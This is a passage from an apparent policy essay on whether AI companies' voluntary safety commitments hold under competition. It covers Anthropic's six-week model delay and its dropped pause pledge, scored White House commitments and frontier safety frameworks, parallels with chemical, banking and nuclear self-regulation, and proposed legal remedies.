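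The six-week delay to pretraining sets Anthropic back only a few days because its researchers keep working in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, they can use what they have learned since November. By the same reasoning, the commercial cost may be much smaller than the lost sales shown in the table. If Anthropic's products fell behind schedule by only three days, the loss in the first row would drop from $6.2 billion to about $440 million.

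The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over more of the research. Lifland's group predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for that model.

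These estimates cover only time, not safety. Forecasts of capabilities don't include the benefit of preventing the theft of a model's weights, and Amodei gave better security as one of the main purposes of the delay. He has also argued that pacing would be most useful if it gained a year or two, which is far more than any of these measures would achieve.

### Can a leader afford restraint, or only a little of it?

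The six-week delay may have been easier for Anthropic because it was already successful. It had about $131 billion in hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and its models were at or near the top of most rankings. A company in third place would have found the delay much harder. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. On this reading, commercial success makes restraint easier, which supports part of Amodei's case for a race to the top.

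A less flattering reading is that Anthropic chose six weeks because competitive pressure ruled out a longer period. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. The gap between what he thinks everyone should do and what he is prepared to do alone is a rough measure of that pressure, although he calls the shorter wait an experiment, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of it. Mowshowitz also read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

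Employees elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible. They have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this pressure, although a rule that slowed everyone would also protect the companies now ahead.

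Both readings can be true, because a company may be rich enough to lose six weeks and still fear losing six months. But the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is better evidence than Anthropic's bank balance, which shows only what it could spend. January will be a harder test, because if Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its security and a rival has just released a better model, extending the delay would put far more of its business at risk than announcing it did.

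## Do voluntary commitments hold when they cost money?

No law required Anthropic to postpone its next model, and none will require it to keep waiting in January if its security still falls short. Most of AI companies' safety promises are also voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become expensive. Older industries have made similar promises for decades, and researchers have checked whether the companies' conduct improved.

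### The chemical industry's pledge

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the public blamed chemical companies in general. Favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could repair the industry's reputation alone, so in 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but these did not say how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

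King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with the pollution reports that American law requires from factories. They covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others like it:

relative emissions = actual emissions − typical emissions for a plant of that size and sector

A plant that releases 120 units when 100 is typical scores +20. If it releases 110 the next year, when 95 is typical, its score improves to +15.

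Members' scores did not improve faster than non-members', and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left after the programme began. The evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore stronger than any evidence that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace.

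Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. Suppose membership costs $2 million a year in paperwork, and the good name it brings protects a clean company from $1 million of trouble with activists and courts, but a dirty one from $5 million. Only the dirty company joins. If the association made members clean up, at a cost of $10 million to the dirty company, that company would stay out. Without such a rule, it gets the good name for the price of the paperwork. (Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly, a possibility that King and Lenox acknowledge.)

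The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002 it said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's own account, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited the research with directly helping to improve the programme. That research depended on a law requiring companies to report their pollution, without which nobody outside the industry could have compared members with non-members.

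### Other pledges, and one that worked

Other voluntary programmes had results similar to Responsible Care's. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran Performance Track for supposedly outstanding companies, but *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that its members were no more responsible than similar companies outside it. *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (Environmental Protection, 2008) describes research on more than 30,000 firms, which found that those outside voluntary programmes did 7.7% better than participants. A more favourable review in the magazine Resources (2007) found improvements of between zero and 28%, depending on the programme.

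In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous rules improved both the environmental and the financial performance of their members. A demanding pledge can therefore pay off financially, perhaps because outsiders have a reason to believe it.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was much larger than these programmes and had weak means of enforcement. From 2021, banks with over 40% of the world's banking assets promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used European lending records to see whether members cut lending to the industries they had targeted. Demand for loans changes for many reasons, so they compared changes:

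effect = (change in targeted lending − change in other lending, at members) − (the same difference at other banks)

Sastry and her co-authors found that joining had no significant effect on members' targeted lending, and they could rule out an effect larger than 2.6%. They measured lending relative to each bank's other loans and compared members with other banks, so if members cut targeted lending by 5% and other banks cut it by 4%, the effect of joining would be one percentage point. Companies that borrowed from members did not reduce their emissions more than other companies did. Members' ratings for environmental and social conduct nevertheless rose substantially after they joined.

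Even this undemanding promise did not last. Members began leaving after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and some American politicians alleged that membership broke antitrust laws against collusion between competitors, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the remaining banks voted in October 2025 to close the alliance.

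The American nuclear industry did better. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sets safety standards for power plants, and the scholar Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members to watch, and regulation limited economic competition between them, so a careful plant was less likely to lose business to a careless one. The institute also had the backing of a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

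Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies. It is otherwise closer to the chemical industry, because its companies compete fiercely and no American regulator can shut down a dangerous model as easily as one can shut down a reactor.

### What AI companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Nine more companies signed later.

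Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero for it, so the scores measure openness as well as conduct. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the promises.

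At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further. Twenty eventually promised to publish frontier safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it within those limits. By late 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

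Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only what each company had written, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
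|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 50% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | – |
| Apple | 13% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |

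OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both measures and are also among the strongest competitors, which is some evidence against the view that competition eliminates every precaution. However, they have more staff to write safety documents, and some White House promises hardly applied to companies that build no large models of their own. G42's third place on frameworks deserves some caution because SaferAI, where Stelling and her co-authors worked, helped G42 write its framework.

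The low framework scores partly reflect a demanding standard, but a company that copied its rivals' best clause on each point would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to release a model, but few give anyone independent the power to object. Eight of the 12 name no executive responsible for risk.

### When a rival is less careful

Several frameworks make a company's precautions depend on what its competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the danger, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's 2025 framework allows a similar adjustment if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The third version of Google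 DeepMind's framework, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a release would add, given what competitors have already released.

These clauses are defensible because if anyone can already download a model that helps to make a weapon, withholding a similar one protects few people and loses its maker sales. But the standard can slip a little with each release. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the most dangerous one on the market, the accepted risk almost doubles after seven releases (1.1⁷ = 1.95).

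Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 with specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August contained no such limits. xAI had promised to share the model's test results but published no report on them at release. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework gave AI that doubled the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the third version gives no number. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have good reasons for such changes, or may do more in private than it says in public, but neither company gave a clear justification.

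In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. This reasoning matches the racing models, in which a company that stops alone gives up its position and may not make the world much safer.

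Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. The policy now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for outside review. Anthropic had revised it four more times by July, and the latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

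Critics replied that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds under competition, the situation it was written for. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Many expected the company to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

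Anthropic later behaved better than those critics expected. Two days after dropping the promise, it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its defence contracts, and in November it delayed its next model, though no pledge required it to. Other companies have also accepted costs. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's classifiers are one such safeguard.

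### Which promises profit sustains

A company that cares only about profit will keep a promise as long as

cost of keeping it < business lost by breaking it + expected penalty

If no law or contract backs a voluntary commitment, a company faces no legal penalty for breaking it, so the commitment depends on whether customers, staff and investors would notice a breach and act on it.

Companies readily keep promises that help sell their products. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study report what their models can do, which helps buyers and is good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their safety teams had enough authority or resources. Model-weight security scored just 17%, but this may reflect secrecy more than neglect, since companies have strong reasons to guard their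 most valuable property.

A promise to pause costs a company nothing until it has a model with dangerous abilities. Keeping the promise then becomes expensive, because that model may also be the most valuable thing the company could sell. Breaking the promise seems to lose little business. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it dropped its pledge. It might have grown even faster if the company had kept the pledge, but customers did not visibly leave.

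Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's classifiers, fall between these extremes because their cost is modest and predictable. A company can afford them for years, though each one becomes harder to defend if rivals do without it and customers notice the difference. Under the five conditions for safety to pay, a promise is most secure when buyers benefit from it and can see that the company has kept it. Promises to protect outsiders from rare disasters are less secure because buyers don't benefit from them and can't see whether the company has kept them.

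### What each remedy repairs

Governments can raise the cost to companies of breaking a voluntary commitment, or replace the commitment with a legal requirement. The main proposals address different market failures.

| Remedy | Failure it mainly repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Outsiders can't see how a company manages risk | A company can promise very little |
| Minimum standards | Careful companies lose ground to careless ones | Regulators may set the wrong standard |
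| Liability | Outsiders bear the harm | Harm may be untraceable or exceed the company's assets |
| Independent audits | Nobody can check a company's word | Findings have no force unless someone acts on them |
| Coordinated pacing | Each company fears losing its lead | Companies may cheat, and antitrust law may forbid it |

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and justify material changes to it, so they can no longer quietly remove their own limits. Violating the framework carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is far too little to enforce an expensive promise. If a six-week delay cost Anthropic even 5% of its recent models' sales, it would lose about $300 million, or 300 times the maximum fine for a violation.

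Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting its own requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The rules apply to every developer that sells such models in the EU, so a company can't gain an advantage there by ignoring them.

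In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, a minimum standard raises safety investment whether it applies to the provider or to its clients. A strict standard also reduces their profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy notes that in another model, where clients don't compete, a weak standard can reduce safety. His model doesn't produce that effect, but it leaves out catastrophic risk, for which the case for a strict standard is strongest.

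Liability makes a company account for harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of its assets. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, but Trout warns that the largest AI companies would insure themselves if the law let them use captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive has little power to refuse its parent, so no independent insurer would price the risk or demand precautions. As a fallback, Trout suggests a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers together cover a risk that none wants to cover alone.

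Audits can make the other remedies work better if they examine results as well as procedures. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Responsible Care also focused on procedures, and members could follow them without polluting less. King and Lenox concluded that enforcement may need "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the result who know enough to judge it. For AI, these outsiders would need access to unreleased models and test results.

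Coordinated pacing addresses the fear of being overtaken. In Gan's model, a rule that bound every company reduced the danger far more than one company's restraint did. But the banking alliance faced antitrust allegations over much milder cooperation, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often prevent trade associations from penalizing their members. AI companies that agreed to delay their products would run a similar legal risk. A government could remove that risk by ordering the delay or exempting the agreement from antitrust law, though companies in other countries might still continue without delay.

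### Preparing for law or postponing it

Supporters argue that voluntary commitments give lawmakers something to build on. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Companies can try out a practice before anyone knows enough to require it, and once one company has adopted it, the others can hardly call it impossible. By that measure, even Anthropic's abandoned promise was useful, because it helped establish the idea that more dangerous abilities should automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

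The opposing argument is that promises make law seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The chemical association had long aimed to protect its members from outside intervention, and Responsible Care gave it something to show critics while members improved no faster than other companies. In AI, the companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI.

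Neither argument is easy to test, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without the promises. The laws in California and Europe show that voluntary practice doesn't always prevent regulation, but that it does influence what the regulation requires. California's legislators could act quickly because the frameworks already existed, but they let each company decide most of what its own framework would promise.
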